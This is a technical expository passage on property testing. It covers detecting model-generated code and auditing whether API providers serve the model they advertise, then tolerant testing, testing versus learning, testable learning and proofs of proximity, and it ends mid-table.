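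The tool runs a global test and a local test. The global test compares how the two collections are spread across the buckets, and rejects if the gap is too large. Another model could produce the right share of likely and unlikely programs but not the same programs, so the local test compares how often each program in a bucket appears in the two collections. It uses nearly the same formula as the test for two unknown distributions. Sorting by probability makes this easier, because the suspect model is about equally likely to produce any program in a bucket. The number of buckets stays small because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible programs.

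The probability of a program is hard to calculate because different token sequences can spell the same text. GPT-2, for example, has at least two ways to write "a!=b". Anubis adds up the probabilities of the sequences it can find, but it may miss some, so its total may be too low.

In the experiments, Anubis used 2,000 programs for each of 164 short Python problems. The suspects were small versions of the coding models DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma, and the researchers mixed their programs with those of a third model. Anubis had to distinguish collections written mostly by the suspect and collections with few of its programs. When the thresholds for the suspect's share were at least 70 percentage points apart, such as at least 90% for the first group and at most 20% for the second, a collection from the first group scored higher than one from the second more than 90% of the time. Accuracy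 fell as the thresholds moved closer together.

The theory would require far more samples than this. Short programs probably help, because a model often writes the same solution twice, so the local test has collisions to count. Longer programs would rarely repeat, so the test would depend almost entirely on the global comparison. Anubis also did much better than DetectGPT, an existing detector, but DetectGPT works on single texts and the researchers had to adapt it to collections.

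### Is the provider running the model it sells?

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed model equality testing in 2024 to catch providers that secretly run a cheaper model. The test compares texts from the provider with texts from a trusted copy of the model and counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. If the models are the same, texts from different sources should agree as often as texts from the same source. To decide whether a difference is significant, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the texts between the two groups and checks how often this produces a difference at least as large. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that this test found significant deviations at 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models.

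Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how well the test works against a provider that tries to avoid detection. They used versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters and replaced some of the texts with output from a quantized copy, which stores its weights less precisely to save money. With 20% of the texts replaced, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it is set to flag an honest provider by mistake. For smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every text came from the quantized copy.

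Partial substitution works so well because the test adds up the squared differences between the two sources in how often each token appears at each position. If the provider replaces only a fifth of its answers, each difference is a fifth of what it would be if it replaced them all, and each square is a 25th. The auditor then needs roughly 25 times as many texts to notice. If the auditor could recognise individual substituted answers, 14 random answers would be enough to catch the provider with 95% confidence, which is why proofs of individual computations, as in IMMACULATE, are so useful.

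Other checks on the text did no better. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish quantized models from the originals, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, although earlier work had reached about 98% when distinguishing entirely different models. Quantization also barely changed benchmark scores. For example, it lowered one Llama model's accuracy on a widely used multiple-choice test from 78.2% to 77.8%. Benchmark questions are also well known, so a provider can recognise the audit. Comparing the single most likely continuation is unreliable too, because the output of real services never exactly matched that of a local copy in 100 attempts.

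Bruckner instead makes the answers as short as possible, asking a model for one word, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and recording how often it gives each answer. Models are bad at choosing randomly. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. With only a few common answers, N is effectively small, so a few dozen samples reveal much of the distribution.

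The full test uses ten such tasks in four languages. Bruckner collected about 326,000 answers from 165 models for less than $35 and compared them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. Two halves of one model's answers typically differed by 0.14, and answers from different models by 0.46. At the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With eight randomly chosen combinations of task and language, or about 120 queries, the error rate was 10.6%.

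These error rates are low enough to help choose which providers to investigate, but too high to justify accusing one of cheating. If 50 of 1,000 providers cheat, a test with a 7.3% error rate would flag about 46 of them and 69 honest providers. The comparison is also less accurate when the reference answers come from a different provider. Among 34 pairs of providers offering the same model, ten were farther apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner lists innocent explanations for such differences, such as updated weights or disclosed quantization.

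This test can also miss partial substitution. Even if the cheaper model never gave the same answers as the real one, replacing 20% of the answers would create a true divergence of at most 0.11. That is less than the 0.14 that sampling noise alone typically produces between two halves of the same model's answers. The experiment used only entirely different models as impostors, so its error rates don't apply to quantized copies or mixtures. A provider might also recognise the prompts. Rewording them should help, but Bruckner has not yet tested whether this changes the answers.

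Token probabilities give the auditor much more information than text. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence that software alone can provide, but the probabilities vary with the hardware and engine even for the correct model, and many providers don't return them. The researchers instead favour secure hardware that certifies which model is running. In their measurements with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3%. But customers can't carry out this check on their own, because the provider has to install the hardware and agree to the certification.

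## Accepting objects that are nearly good

Moving the largest value in a sorted list of a million entries to the middle leaves the list at a distance of one in a million from sorted, because changing that one entry sorts it again. But every binary search starts at the middle entry, and a search for any value to the right of it now turns left and fails. About half of searches fail, so the binary-search tester with 299 searches is practically certain to reject the list.

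A standard tester is allowed to do this, but real data usually contain a few errors, and a user may want to accept them.

The junta tester is just as strict. *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing* (Chen and Patel, 2023) points out that standard junta testers reject as soon as they find too many relevant variables, however little those variables matter. Suppose a classifier follows a five-feature rule but reverses its answer when ten other features are all 1, which happens on about 0.1% of inputs. Over 1,050 rounds, the tester has a roughly 85% chance of finding a sixth relevant feature and rejecting this classifier.

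### Two thresholds instead of one

Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld (2004), in *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation*, introduced testers with two thresholds, e1 and e2, where e1 is smaller than e2. A tolerant tester must meet two conditions:

- if the object's distance from the property is at most e1, it accepts with probability at least 2/3;
- if the distance exceeds e2, it rejects with probability at least 2/3.

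Between the thresholds, it may give either answer. A standard tester is the case where e1 is 0 and e2 is epsilon.

When the distance is an error rate, the tester can become tolerant by drawing more items and allowing a few bad ones. The table gives the number of draws needed for 95% confidence in both accepting and rejecting when e2 is 1%.

| e1 | Draws | Reject if the sample contains |
|---|---|---|
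| 0 | 299 | any bad item |
| 0.1% | 628 | 3 or more bad items |
| 0.5% | about 3,140 | 23 or more |
| 0.9% | about 102,000 | about 970 or more |

A collection with 0.1% bad items fails 26% of the time if the tester draws 299 items and allows no bad ones, but less than 3% of the time if it draws 628 and allows up to two. The number of draws needed rises steeply as the thresholds for accepting and rejecting approach each other, because the tester then has to measure the error rate precisely.

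Tolerant testing is in fact nearly the same task as estimating the distance. Given an estimate that is accurate to within half the gap between e1 and e2, a checker can accept if the estimate is at or below the midpoint and reject otherwise. Ron (2025), in *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant*, also describes the reverse conversion, for a tolerant tester that works with any pair of thresholds:

1. Start with the range from 0 to 1.
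2. Run the tester with e1 and e2 one third and two thirds of the way along the range, several times, and take the majority answer.
3. If it accepts, discard the top third of the range. If it rejects, discard the bottom third.
4. Repeat until the range is narrow enough, and return its midpoint.

Ten rounds give the distance to within one percentage point. The later rounds cost the most because their thresholds are closest together.

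### When tolerance comes free

Some standard testers are already slightly tolerant. Suppose a tester makes q queries and each query, taken on its own, is equally likely to read any place in the object. If an object differs from a good one in a fraction d of places, the tester reads one of those places with probability at most q·d. Otherwise it behaves as it would on the good object, so its probability of accepting falls by at most q·d. Goldreich (2016), in *Ramifications and related topics*, concludes that such a tester, repeated a few times to restore the original error probability, tolerates distances up to 1/(10q).

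The linearity test meets this condition, because x, y and x + y are each uniformly random. At epsilon = 1%, it makes 330 queries in 110 rounds. A function that differs from a linear one on 0.01% of inputs therefore passes at least 96.7% of the time, and one that differs on 0.1% passes at least 67% of the time, so the test is already a tolerant tester with e1 = 0.1% and e2 = 1%. However, a function that differs on 0.5% of inputs passes only about 19% of the time.

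To tolerate up to 0.5% wrong entries, we can count failed rounds instead of rejecting at the first failure. At distance 0.5%, each round fails with probability at most 1.5%, since each of its three queries has a 0.5% chance of hitting a wrong entry. Beyond distance 1%, the probability is at least 2.94%, by the sharper bound for this test. We can separate the two cases with 95% confidence by running 1,150 rounds, which takes 3,450 queries, and rejecting if 25 or more fail.

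Counting failed searches doesn't let the binary-search tester distinguish a nearly sorted list from one that is far from sorted. Half the searches fail on the list with one misplaced entry, but half also fail on 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, …, which is at distance 1/2 from sorted. This happens because the queries are far from uniform, and every search reads the middle entry.

Parnas and colleagues instead estimate how many out-of-order pairs one can pick without using any entry twice. Once no more pairs can be picked, sorting the list requires changing at least one entry in each pair, and changing both entries in every pair is enough. The number of pairs therefore determines the distance to within a factor of two.

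Comparing each entry with the median reveals such pairs. The left half of the list has as many entries above the median as the right half has at or below it, and any pair with one entry from each group is out of order. The algorithm estimates the size of these groups from random samples. It then looks for further pairs within each half, following only a few random branches to save queries.

This gives a tolerant tester for any e2 above 2·e1, with a number of queries polynomial in log n. The original bound contains the seventh power of log n, which exceeds a billion for a list of a million entries. Some later algorithms reduced the bound to about log n divided by the distance, and others removed the factor of two but use more queries.

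For some graph properties, distance estimation is simpler. The number of cables that must be added to connect a network is one less than its number of components. If each computer has the value 1/s, where s is the number of computers in its component, the values in each component add up to 1, so the total is the number of components. Ron describes an algorithm that estimates this total by exploring around random computers and using the value 0 for those in components above a certain size. In a network of a million computers with at most five million cables, 3,200 searches that each stop after 80 computers are enough to estimate the distance to within one percentage point.

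### Why tolerance is expensive for juntas

Standard testing for k-juntas takes about k log k queries at a fixed epsilon. A tolerant tester can't reject when it finds one variable too many, so it has to work out how well the best k variables explain the function. Let S be a set of k variables. For each setting of S, the best junta on S returns the function's more common answer. If we write the answers as +1 and −1, then

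distance to juntas on S = 1/2 − 1/2 · average of |mean answer|,

where the mean is over the other variables and the average is over the settings of S. For a single set S, this is easy to estimate by querying several inputs that agree on S. But with 100 variables and k = 50, there are about 10^29 sets, and inputs chosen to agree on one set rarely agree on another.

In *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators*, Nadimpalli and Patel (2024) use the same queries for every set. When the function has about 2k variables, they pick a random input and query every input that differs from it in at most about √k bits. For any set S, some of these inputs keep the variables in S fixed and vary the rest, and the answers are enough to estimate the function's mean with S fixed. A much smaller neighbourhood wouldn't work, because the majority function returns each answer half the time,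 but around most inputs it gives the same answer everywhere within a small fraction of √k changes. When the function has more variables, they first smooth it by adding random noise to its inputs.

The number of queries is about 2^(√k) for fixed thresholds, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and Nadimpalli and Patel prove that non-adaptive testers can't do better. In *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*, Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025) reduce the number to about 2^(k^(1/3)) with an adaptive tester. For k = 1,000, k^(1/3) is 10, but the exponent also contains powers of log k. A single factor of log2 k would raise the number of queries to about 2^100.

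The best lower bound for adaptive testers is much smaller. Chen and Patel compare random functions with functions that have a hidden set of variables J. In the second family, for every setting of the variables outside J, an odd number of the settings of J give 1. This brings the functions slightly closer to juntas, but an algorithm can detect the pattern only after querying two inputs that differ in exactly the variables of J. If J contains 5 of 105 variables, there are about 97 million possible choices of J. Since q queries form about q²/2 pairs, the algorithm needs on the order of 10,000 queries.

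A larger J is harder to find but makes the two families more alike. The resulting lower bound is k raised to a power proportional to log(1/(e2 − e1)), which is only polynomial in k for fixed thresholds. Tal and Yuan (2026) note in *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* that even for e1 = 1% and e2 = 49%, no one has ruled out a tester that makes polynomially many queries, or found one that makes substantially fewer than 2^(k^(1/3)).

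A checker who can accept a weaker guarantee can use fewer queries. *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (Iyer, Tal and Whitmeyer, 2021) describes an earlier tester with an adjustable setting ρ between 0 and 1. It tolerates e1 = ρ·e2/16 and makes on the order of k log k/(e2·ρ·(1 − ρ)^k) queries. With ρ = 1/2, tolerance multiplies the number of queries by 64 for k = 5, but by over two quadrillion for k = 50. Lowering ρ to 1/50 reduces the factor for k = 50 to 137, but e1 is then only 1/800 of e2.

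The other option is to reject only functions that are far from juntas on more variables. A polynomial number of queries can distinguish a classifier within distance e1 of some five-feature rule from one at least e2 away from every 20-feature rule, if e2 is at least 16 times e1. This may be enough for someone checking that a model uses few features. Quantum computers would also help. *Efficient Non-Adaptive Quantum Algorithms for Tolerant Junta Testing* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs only O(k log k) quantum queries when e2 is more than four times e1.

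### Monotone functions

The lender from the earlier example might want a tolerant tester, which would accept a rule that treats only a few unusual records unfairly. Standard monotonicity testing takes about √n queries for a rule based on n yes-or-no facts. Chen, De and colleagues (2023) prove in *Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas* that, for certain fixed thresholds, a non-adaptive tolerant tester needs a number of queries exponential in n^(1/4). The best known method takes about 2^(√n) queries. It learns an approximation to the closest monotone function and measures how often that approximation disagrees with the lender's rule.

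A polynomial number of queries is enough if e2 is about √n times e1, up to logarithmic factors. For 100 facts, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the tester would accept rules within 1% of monotone and reject those more than 10% away. Including those factors widens the gap.

### Where testable properties always have tolerant testers

In the dense graph model, every testable property also has a tolerant tester. Eldar Fischer and Ilan Newman proved that if the number of queries needed to test a graph property doesn't depend on n, neither does the number needed to estimate a graph's distance from the property. Their bound for estimation was a tower of exponents. *Testing versus estimation of graph properties, revisited* (2023) lowered it to a double exponential, which still has more than 300 digits when the standard tester samples only ten vertices. Carenini and Seth then proved in *Testing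 Implies Distance Estimation with Polynomial Loss* (2026) that distance estimation needs at most polynomially more queries than testing.

Hatami and Lovett (2013), in *Estimating the distance from testable affine-invariant properties*, prove a similar result for functions over a fixed finite field. It covers properties that don't depend on the choice of coordinates, such as being a cubic polynomial. Their estimator picks a random subspace of fixed dimension, reads the function there and calculates how far the restricted function is from having the property.

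Other kinds of objects offer no such guarantee. *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties* (Fischer and Fortnow, 2006) gives a simple example. A good object consists of n − 1 copies of a list f, which contains the numbers from 1 to n in some order, and one copy of its inverse g, which gives the position of each number in f. A standard tester uses few queries to check that the copies agree and that looking up random numbers in f, then looking up the results in g, returns the original numbers.

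But g occupies only 1/n of the object. For large n, a tolerant tester must accept even if g is entirely wrong, so it has to decide from f alone whether any number appears twice, which is much harder. A database whose quick check depends on a small index has the same weakness.

For strings of bits, Fischer and Fortnow replace g with a proof that a verifier can check in a few places. They obtain a property that takes a constant number of queries to test, but at least n^c to test tolerantly, for some constant c above 0. Ben-Eliezer, Fischer and colleagues raise this lower bound to almost n in *Hard properties with (very) short PCPPs and their applications* (2019).

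The table compares the two kinds of testing for fixed thresholds, omitting constants and smaller factors.

| Property | Standard testing | Tolerant testing |
|---|---|---|
| sorted list | log n | polynomial in log n |
| k-junta, non-adaptive | k^(3/2) | 2^(√k) |
| k-junta, adaptive | k log k | between a polynomial in k and 2^(k^(1/3)) |
| monotone function of n bits, non-adaptive | √n | between 2^(n^(1/4)) and 2^(√n) |
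| uniform distribution on N values | √N | N/log N |
| dense graph property testable with q queries | q | polynomial in q |

### Choosing the thresholds and reading a rejection

The lower threshold, e1, should reflect how many errors an acceptable object can contain. If lists that have worked well had up to 0.2% of their entries out of place, setting e1 at 0.1% would lead the tester to reject some usable lists. The upper threshold, e2, should be the distance at which accepting the object would do more harm than the user can tolerate. Both thresholds must use the same distance measure, whether that is a share of entries or of lookups.

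If the gap between e1 and e2 is so narrow that the test would have to read too much of the object, the checker has to lower e1 or raise e2. Lowering e1 produces more false alarms, which is reasonable if a slower, exact check can review every rejection. Raising e2 lets worse objects through, and no later check will catch them if the user relies on the acceptance.

When a standard tester with one-sided error rejects an object, the object certainly has a defect, but the defect may be a single entry. When a tolerant tester rejects, the object is probably more than e1 from the property, which is usually more useful to know but is not certain. Goldreich explains why a tolerant tester with one-sided error, which never rejects an object within e1 of the property, would be almost useless. Suppose it sometimes rejects a far object after reading a set Q of places. If we copy that object's values at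 Q into a good object, the tester will sometimes reject the result too, so the result must be more than e1 from the property. Since the result differs from the good object only at Q, Q must contain more than an e1 fraction of all places. For a billion entries and e1 = 0.1%, the tester would have to read more than a million of them.

A rejection also doesn't show that the distance exceeds e2, because the tester may reject an object whose distance is between e1 and e2. To claim that more than 1% of a list is wrong, a checker must therefore set e1, not e2, to 1%.

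## Testing compared with learning the object

A checker can try to learn the object and see whether the attempt works, instead of using a tester designed for the property. A learner for a class of functions reads some values of an unknown function f and outputs a hypothesis h, which is a complete description of a function. If f belongs to the class, h must be within a chosen distance of f with probability at least 2/3; otherwise, h can be anything.

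### Turning a learner into a tester

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron showed that a learner can serve as a tester:

1. Run the learner on f with accuracy epsilon/2.
2. Reject if the hypothesis h is not in the class.
3. Compare f with h on fresh random inputs, and reject if they disagree on more than about three quarters of an epsilon fraction.

If f is in the class, the learner's hypothesis h is probably within epsilon/2 of f and passes the comparison. If f is epsilon-far from the class, it differs from every member, including h, on more than an epsilon fraction of inputs, so the comparison probably rejects h, however the learner chose it.

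Comparing the learned hypothesis h with the object takes O(1/epsilon) samples. These must be fresh because the learner may have fitted h to the values it has already read. The comparison is a tolerant test that distinguishes an error rate of at most epsilon/2 from one of at least epsilon. At epsilon = 1%, it needs about 3,140 samples for 95% confidence. If the learner is accurate to 0.1%, 628 samples are enough, but the learner takes more resources to run.

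If the learner fails a third of the time and the comparison that follows errs 5% of the time, the tester accepts a good function only about 63% of the time. Goldreich corrects this by making the tester accept 20% of the time without looking at the result. It then accepts good functions at least 70% of the time and still rejects far ones 76% of the time.

The proof requires a proper learner, meaning one that always outputs a member of the class. Suppose we want to test whether f is a decision tree with at most 10 leaves, but the learner may output trees with up to 1,000. If f is a 500-leaf tree that is far from every 10-leaf tree, the learner might return an almost perfect copy of f, which would pass the comparison.

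A tester can still use an improper learner if it also searches the class for a member close to h. Goldreich's version learns f to within 0.3·epsilon and rejects if no member is within 0.3·epsilon of h. If f is epsilon-far from the class and h passes this search, h must differ from f by at least 0.7·epsilon, which the comparison detects. The search doesn't read any more of f, but it may have to go through the whole class, and even the class of linear functions of 100 bits has more than 10^30 members.

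### Properties that are much cheaper to test

Testing therefore never takes many more queries than proper learning, and it can take far fewer. We can learn a linear function of n bits by querying the n inputs that contain a single 1, since each answer shows whether that bit belongs to the parity. Comparing the learned function with the original on 299 random inputs then gives a tester for epsilon = 1%. This takes 599 queries for 300 bits and 1,000,299 for a million bits, while the linearity test takes 303 in both cases.

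Any learner needs a number of answers that grows with n. With n − 1 one-bit answers, a learner can distinguish at most half of the 2^n linear functions, and no single hypothesis is within 1% of two different linear functions.

Testing also takes far fewer queries than learning for juntas. Twenty relevant variables have about a million possible settings, and the function's output for each can be chosen freely. A learner that must be 99% accurate has to read about 98% of these outputs, since it can only guess the rest. By the same calculation as for the five-feature classifier, the junta tester needs only about 6,100 queries to test for 20 relevant variables among 10,000. The learner also has to identify the relevant variables. Even if f just copies one of its n input bits, finding out which one takes about log2(n) queries, whereas the tester's query count has a limit that doesn't depend on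 n.

### Learning a function without finding its variables

In *Testing for Concise Representations*, Diakonikolas, Lee and colleagues still test by learning, but avoid the queries needed to identify the relevant variables. Their method, testing by implicit learning, works for classes in which every function is close to one in the class that depends on only a few variables.

A fraud filter might flag a transaction if it matches at least one of 10 patterns, each a list of yes-or-no conditions. A pattern with 14 or more conditions matches at most one in 16,384 random inputs, so deleting all such patterns changes less than 0.07% of the outputs. The remaining patterns have at most 13 conditions each, so the filter now uses at most 130 features, however many a transaction has.

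The tester works as follows:

1. Divide the variables into random blocks and find the blocks that affect the output, as the junta tester does. Reject if there are too many.
2. Draw random inputs and query f on each. For each input, record only the value of the relevant variable in each of these blocks, together with the output.
3. Accept if some function in the class, applied to these few recorded bits, gives all the recorded outputs.

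Servedio's *Testing by Implicit Learning (survey)* uses on the order of k² blocks for k relevant variables, so that each block is likely to contain at most one of them.

The tester can find the value of a block's relevant variable without knowing where in the block it is. It splits the block's positions into those where the input has a 1 and those where it has a 0. It then takes other random inputs, redraws their values at the first set of positions, and checks whether the output ever changes. If it does, the relevant variable is in that set, so its value in the original input was 1. The resulting examples are 130 bits long instead of a million, and an ordinary learning procedure can use them.

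For filters with s patterns or decision trees of size s, this takes about s⁴/epsilon² queries, up to logarithmic factors and regardless of n. With 10 patterns and epsilon = 1%, that is about 100 million queries. The running time is a bigger obstacle, because the last step tries every candidate, and there are more than 10^200 ways to write 10 patterns of up to 13 conditions on 130 variables.

### When the tester sees only random examples

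All these savings depend on the tester choosing its inputs. If it receives only random examples from an unknown distribution, testing often takes nearly as many examples as learning. The reason involves the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is.

A class of functions shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class gives those labels. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, a straight line can separate three points in a plane in every possible way if they don't lie on one line, but it can't do this for any four points. Halfspaces in the plane therefore have VC dimension 3, and halfspaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1. For a fixed epsilon, the number of random examples needed to learn a class under an unknown distribution is proportional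 to the VC dimension of the class.

Labels on a shattered set can't rule out membership in the class, because every labeling of the set fits some function in the class. For example, halfspaces in 100 dimensions shatter any 101 points in general position, so a tester with one-sided error can't reject after seeing only the labels on those points.

*VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2020) extends this to testers with two-sided error. Suppose 505 points in general position in 100 dimensions are labelled at random. If the unknown distribution covers only 101 of the points, some halfspace fits all their labels, and the tester must accept. If it covers all 505 evenly, the tester almost certainly must reject, because fewer than one labelling in 10^30 is within 1% of any halfspace. The tester must therefore distinguish distributions that cover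 few points from those that cover many. This is the coverage problem for datasets, which takes on the order of N/log N samples for N possible values.

The argument works for any class of VC dimension d that shatters every size-d subset of some set of at least 5d points. Testing such a class takes at least on the order of d/log d samples. The table gives some of the resulting bounds, without constant factors.

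| Class | VC dimension | Samples needed to test, at least |
|---|---|---|
| unions of k intervals on a line | k | k/log k |
| halfspaces in n dimensions | n | n/log n |
| intersections of k halfspaces | nk·log k | nk/log(nk) |

A large VC dimension alone doesn't make a class hard to test. For example, the class of n-bit functions that return 1 whenever the first bit is 1 has VC dimension 2^(n−1), but O(1/epsilon) samples are enough to test for it, because the tester only has to look for an input that starts with 1 and has output 0. Blais and colleagues also show that juntas and monotone functions take fewer samples to test than to learn, by a polynomial factor.

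### Deciding whether a class is worth learning

*Property Testing* (Ron, 2008) describes testing as a way to choose a hypothesis class before learning. If labels are expensive, a test that needs only a few could show that no halfspace fits the data before anyone pays for enough labels to train one.

In practice, a tester often can't choose its inputs freely. *Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of medical diagnosis. Researchers can run an expensive test on any patient in a database, but they can't find out whether the patient would still have the disease if some features were different. This rules out the junta tester, which changes features and checks whether the output changes. Balcan and colleagues study testers that receive many unlabelled examples and choose which ones to have labelled.

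The next table shows how many labels it takes to test for a halfspace at a fixed epsilon. It omits constant factors and most logarithmic ones.

| Source of labels | Distribution of inputs | Order of labels | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| any input | standard Gaussian | constant | does not grow with n |
| chosen from a pool of examples | standard Gaussian | between n^(1/3) and √n | 22 to 100 |
| random examples | standard Gaussian | √n | 100 |
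| random examples | unknown | between n/log n and n | 1,100 to 10,000 |
| random examples, for learning | unknown | n | 10,000 |

Suppose each label costs $100, and take these figures at face value. Testing then costs $10,000 if the inputs are Gaussian, and learning costs $1 million. Testing first saves money on average if there is more than a 1% chance that the data are far from every halfspace. If the distribution is unknown, that chance must be at least 11%.

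For each pair of examples, the Gaussian tester multiplies the two labels, written as +1 and −1, by the inner product of the two inputs, which is positive when they point in similar directions. For a halfspace through the origin, inputs with the same label tend to point the same way, and the average over all pairs is 2/π, or about 0.64. For a function that returns +1 when the first two coordinates have the same sign, the average is 0. When inputs have n coordinates, individual products vary by about √n, so the tester needs on the order of n pairs, which it can get from about √n examples. With n = 10,000, 1,000 examples give an estimate of the average with a standard error of about 0.14, enough to distinguish these two functions. Distinguishing a halfspace from a function closer to one takes more examples.

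This low count depends heavily on the assumption about the inputs. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* proves that if the variance may be slightly larger in some directions, a tester needs at least about n^(2/3) random examples, or 460 instead of 100. No finite number of samples can confirm that a distribution is Gaussian.

Mislabelled data are another problem, since a standard tester may reject data that a halfspace fits 99.5% of the time. A tolerant tester would accept such data, but Blais and colleagues prove that it needs at least about n/log n queries when the distribution is unknown, even if it can choose which inputs to query.

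For some classes, choosing examples from a pool helps much more. Balcan and colleagues test for unions of k intervals with O(1/epsilon⁴) labels, whatever k is, while learning takes on the order of k labels. But at epsilon = 10%, 1/epsilon⁴ is 10,000, so the saving may appear only when there are thousands of intervals. For functions that copy one of n input bits, testing from a pool and learning both take about log n labels.

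### Learners that check their own assumptions

A learner can also depend on an assumption that nobody can verify. When some labels are wrong, the aim is usually to find a hypothesis whose error rate is at most epsilon above that of the best function in the class. For halfspaces, known algorithms do this in time polynomial in n for any fixed epsilon if the inputs are Gaussian. Without an assumption about the inputs, the known methods take exponential time.

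Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed testable learning, in which the algorithm may reject its data instead of returning a hypothesis. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

- if it returns a hypothesis, the error rate is at most epsilon above the best possible, whatever the distribution of inputs;
- if the inputs follow the assumed distribution, it returns a hypothesis.

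Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's algorithm for halfspaces estimates the moments of the inputs, which are averages of products of a few coordinates, and rejects if these differ too much from a Gaussian's moments. Otherwise it fits a low-degree polynomial to the labels. They prove that matching moments are enough for low-degree polynomials to approximate every halfspace well, even if the inputs are otherwise far from Gaussian.

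The algorithm takes time n^(1/epsilon⁴), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Later work reduced the exponent to about 1/epsilon², which still gives a running time of around n^100 when epsilon is 10%. For some other classes, checking the assumption takes far longer than learning. Under the uniform distribution, an algorithm can learn monotone functions of n bits in time exponential in about √n, but every testable learner for them needs time exponential in n.

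Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, explain why a weaker check than closeness in total variation distance can be enough. They test whether any function in a chosen class has noticeably different averages under the distribution and the reference. This takes O(d/epsilon²) samples for a class of VC dimension d. For halfspaces on 100 bits and epsilon = 10%, that is on the order of 10,000 samples, compared with about 100 quadrillion to test uniformity in total variation distance. The same check helps verify a model trained by an untrusted party. Chen and colleagues apply the idea of testable learning to property testing with distribution-robust testers, which can abstain.

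### Quality control for a single object

Sometimes there is only one object to check, such as a social network on which someone wants to run an algorithm designed for random graphs. In the simplest model of a random graph, each pair of vertices has an edge with probability p, independently of the others. A single graph isn't enough to determine whether it came from this model, because the model can produce any graph.

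In *Quality control in sublinear time*, Marcussen, Rubinfeld and Sudan (2025) set a weaker requirement. The user chooses a measure of quality that is close to 1 for almost all objects from the model, such as the number of triangles divided by its expected value. The algorithm must accept almost all objects drawn from the model. It must also reject, with probability at least 2/3, every object whose quality differs from 1 by more than epsilon, even if an adversary built it. It may reject an object of good quality that the model rarely produces.

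For triangles, this takes about 1/p queries, up to logarithmic factors, while estimating the number of triangles in an arbitrary large graph takes about 1/p³. At p = 1%, that is 100 queries compared with a million, ignoring constant factors. For cliques of k vertices, the exponent of 1/p is proportional to k, compared with at least k² for arbitrary graphs.

The algorithm can read less of the graph because it is allowed to reject unusual graphs for any reason. Suppose half the vertices are all connected to each other and the rest have no edges. The number of cliques in a random sample of vertices depends heavily on how many come from the connected half, so the sample gives a poor estimate. But when p is small, this graph has far too many edges for the model, so the algorithm can reject it without estimating the number of cliques.

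The clique algorithm of Marcussen and colleagues samples a set of vertices and checks that, within the sample, each vertex has about the expected number of neighbours and each pair of vertices has about the expected number in common. If both checks pass, the clique counts in the sample must be close to their expected values, and the proof extends this to the whole graph. A rejection doesn't show that the clique count is wrong, because a graph with the right number of cliques can still fail if a few vertices in the sample have too many neighbours.

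## Checking with help from an untrusted party

Sometimes another party has already read the whole object and claims that it has a certain property. That party could be the seller of a dataset, a cloud company or the developer of a model. We call this party the prover and the checker the verifier. The verifier wants to use the prover's knowledge without trusting the prover.

A proof of proximity is evidence that makes this possible. The verifier reads everything the prover sends, but only a few places in the object, and must meet two conditions:

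- if the object has the property, an honest prover can make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3;
- if the object is epsilon-far from the property, the verifier rejects with probability at least 2/3, whatever the prover sends.

In an ordinary interactive proof, the verifier reads the whole object and questions the prover about it, while in a probabilistically checkable proof it reads only a few places in the proof.

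### A short written proof

In the simplest case, the prover sends one message. If the message can be any length, this method works for every property, because the prover can send a copy of the object. The verifier checks that the copy has the property and compares it with the object at 299 random places, which is enough for epsilon = 1% and 95% confidence. But the verifier then has to read a message as long as the object. *Non-Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (Gur and Rothblum, 2013) therefore counts the length of the message as well as the number of queries.

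For some properties, a very short proof is enough. Suppose the prover claims that a string of n bits consists of two palindromes of even length, such as 0110 followed by 101101. The proof is the position where the first palindrome ends, which takes 40 bits to write for a string of a trillion bits. The verifier picks random positions, compares each bit with its mirror image in the same palindrome, and rejects if any two differ.

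If the string is epsilon-far from the property, this test works whatever dividing point the prover names. Changing one bit repairs a mismatched pair, so there must be more than epsilon·n mismatched pairs. Each pair covers two positions, so more than a 2·epsilon fraction of positions are in mismatched pairs. At epsilon = 1%, checking 149 random positions against their partners finds a mismatch with at least 95% probability. This takes 298 queries, however long the string is.

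Alon, Krivelevich and colleagues proved that a tester that doesn't know the dividing point needs about √n queries. Any two positions mirror each other for at most one of the roughly n/2 possible dividing points. If the dividing point is random, q queries therefore include a mirrored pair with probability at most about q²/n. Without a mirrored pair, the tester can't distinguish a string made of two random palindromes from a completely random string, which is almost always far from the property.

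Gur and Rothblum give other examples. To prove that a function is a k-junta, the prover names the k relevant variables, and the verifier checks that changing the others doesn't affect the output. To prove that a dense graph is bipartite, the prover lists which of two groups each vertex belongs to, and the verifier checks that no edge joins random pairs of vertices in the same group. The table compares the number of queries these verifiers make with the number unaided testers make.

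| Claim | Length of proof | Queries with proof | Queries without |
|---|---|---|---|
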